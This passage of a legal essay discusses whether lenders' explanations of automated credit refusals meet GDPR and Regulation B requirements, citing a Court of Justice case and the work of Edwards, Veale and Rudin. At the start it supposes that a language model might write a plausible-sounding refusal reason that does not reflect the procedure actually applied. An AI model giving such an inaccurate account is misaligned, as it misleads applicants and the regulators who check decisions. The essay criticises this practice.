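The lender might also send reasons that only sound right. High debt is a common reason for refusing a loan, so a clerk might tick it on a form, or a language model might write it in a letter. If the network ignores debt, the applicant may spend a year paying it off and be refused again. The letter would be understandable, but it wouldn't describe the procedure "actually applied", which the GDPR requires, or give a principal reason for the refusal, which Regulation B requires.

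CK could tell something was wrong with Dun & Bradstreet's account only because it described her credit as good when the operator had refused her as a bad risk. The Vienna court worried that the right to information would be useless if companies could give false information undetected. The Court of Justice replied that people can check the accuracy of their own data under another part of Article 15, and that the company would have to explain any difference between the real assessment and what it had told her. It did not say that applicants must receive enough information to verify the explanation themselves.

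That leaves much of the checking to officials. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company. With access to the lender's network, they could rerun it to test the clerk's letter. But to test a claim about the network's process, they would need someone who could make sense of its inner workings. In 2017, Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to an explanation was the right remedy and thought audits of inputs and outputs could be more effective. Such audits could also catch a false counterfactual that no single applicant would notice.

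The lender is responsible for the letter even if nobody audits it. The model's complexity is no excuse, so staff who can't find out why their network refused someone can't send a plausible guess instead. They may choose to replace the network with a short formula, as Rudin recommends. The law doesn't require a formula, but with one they could read the true reasons directly from the model.
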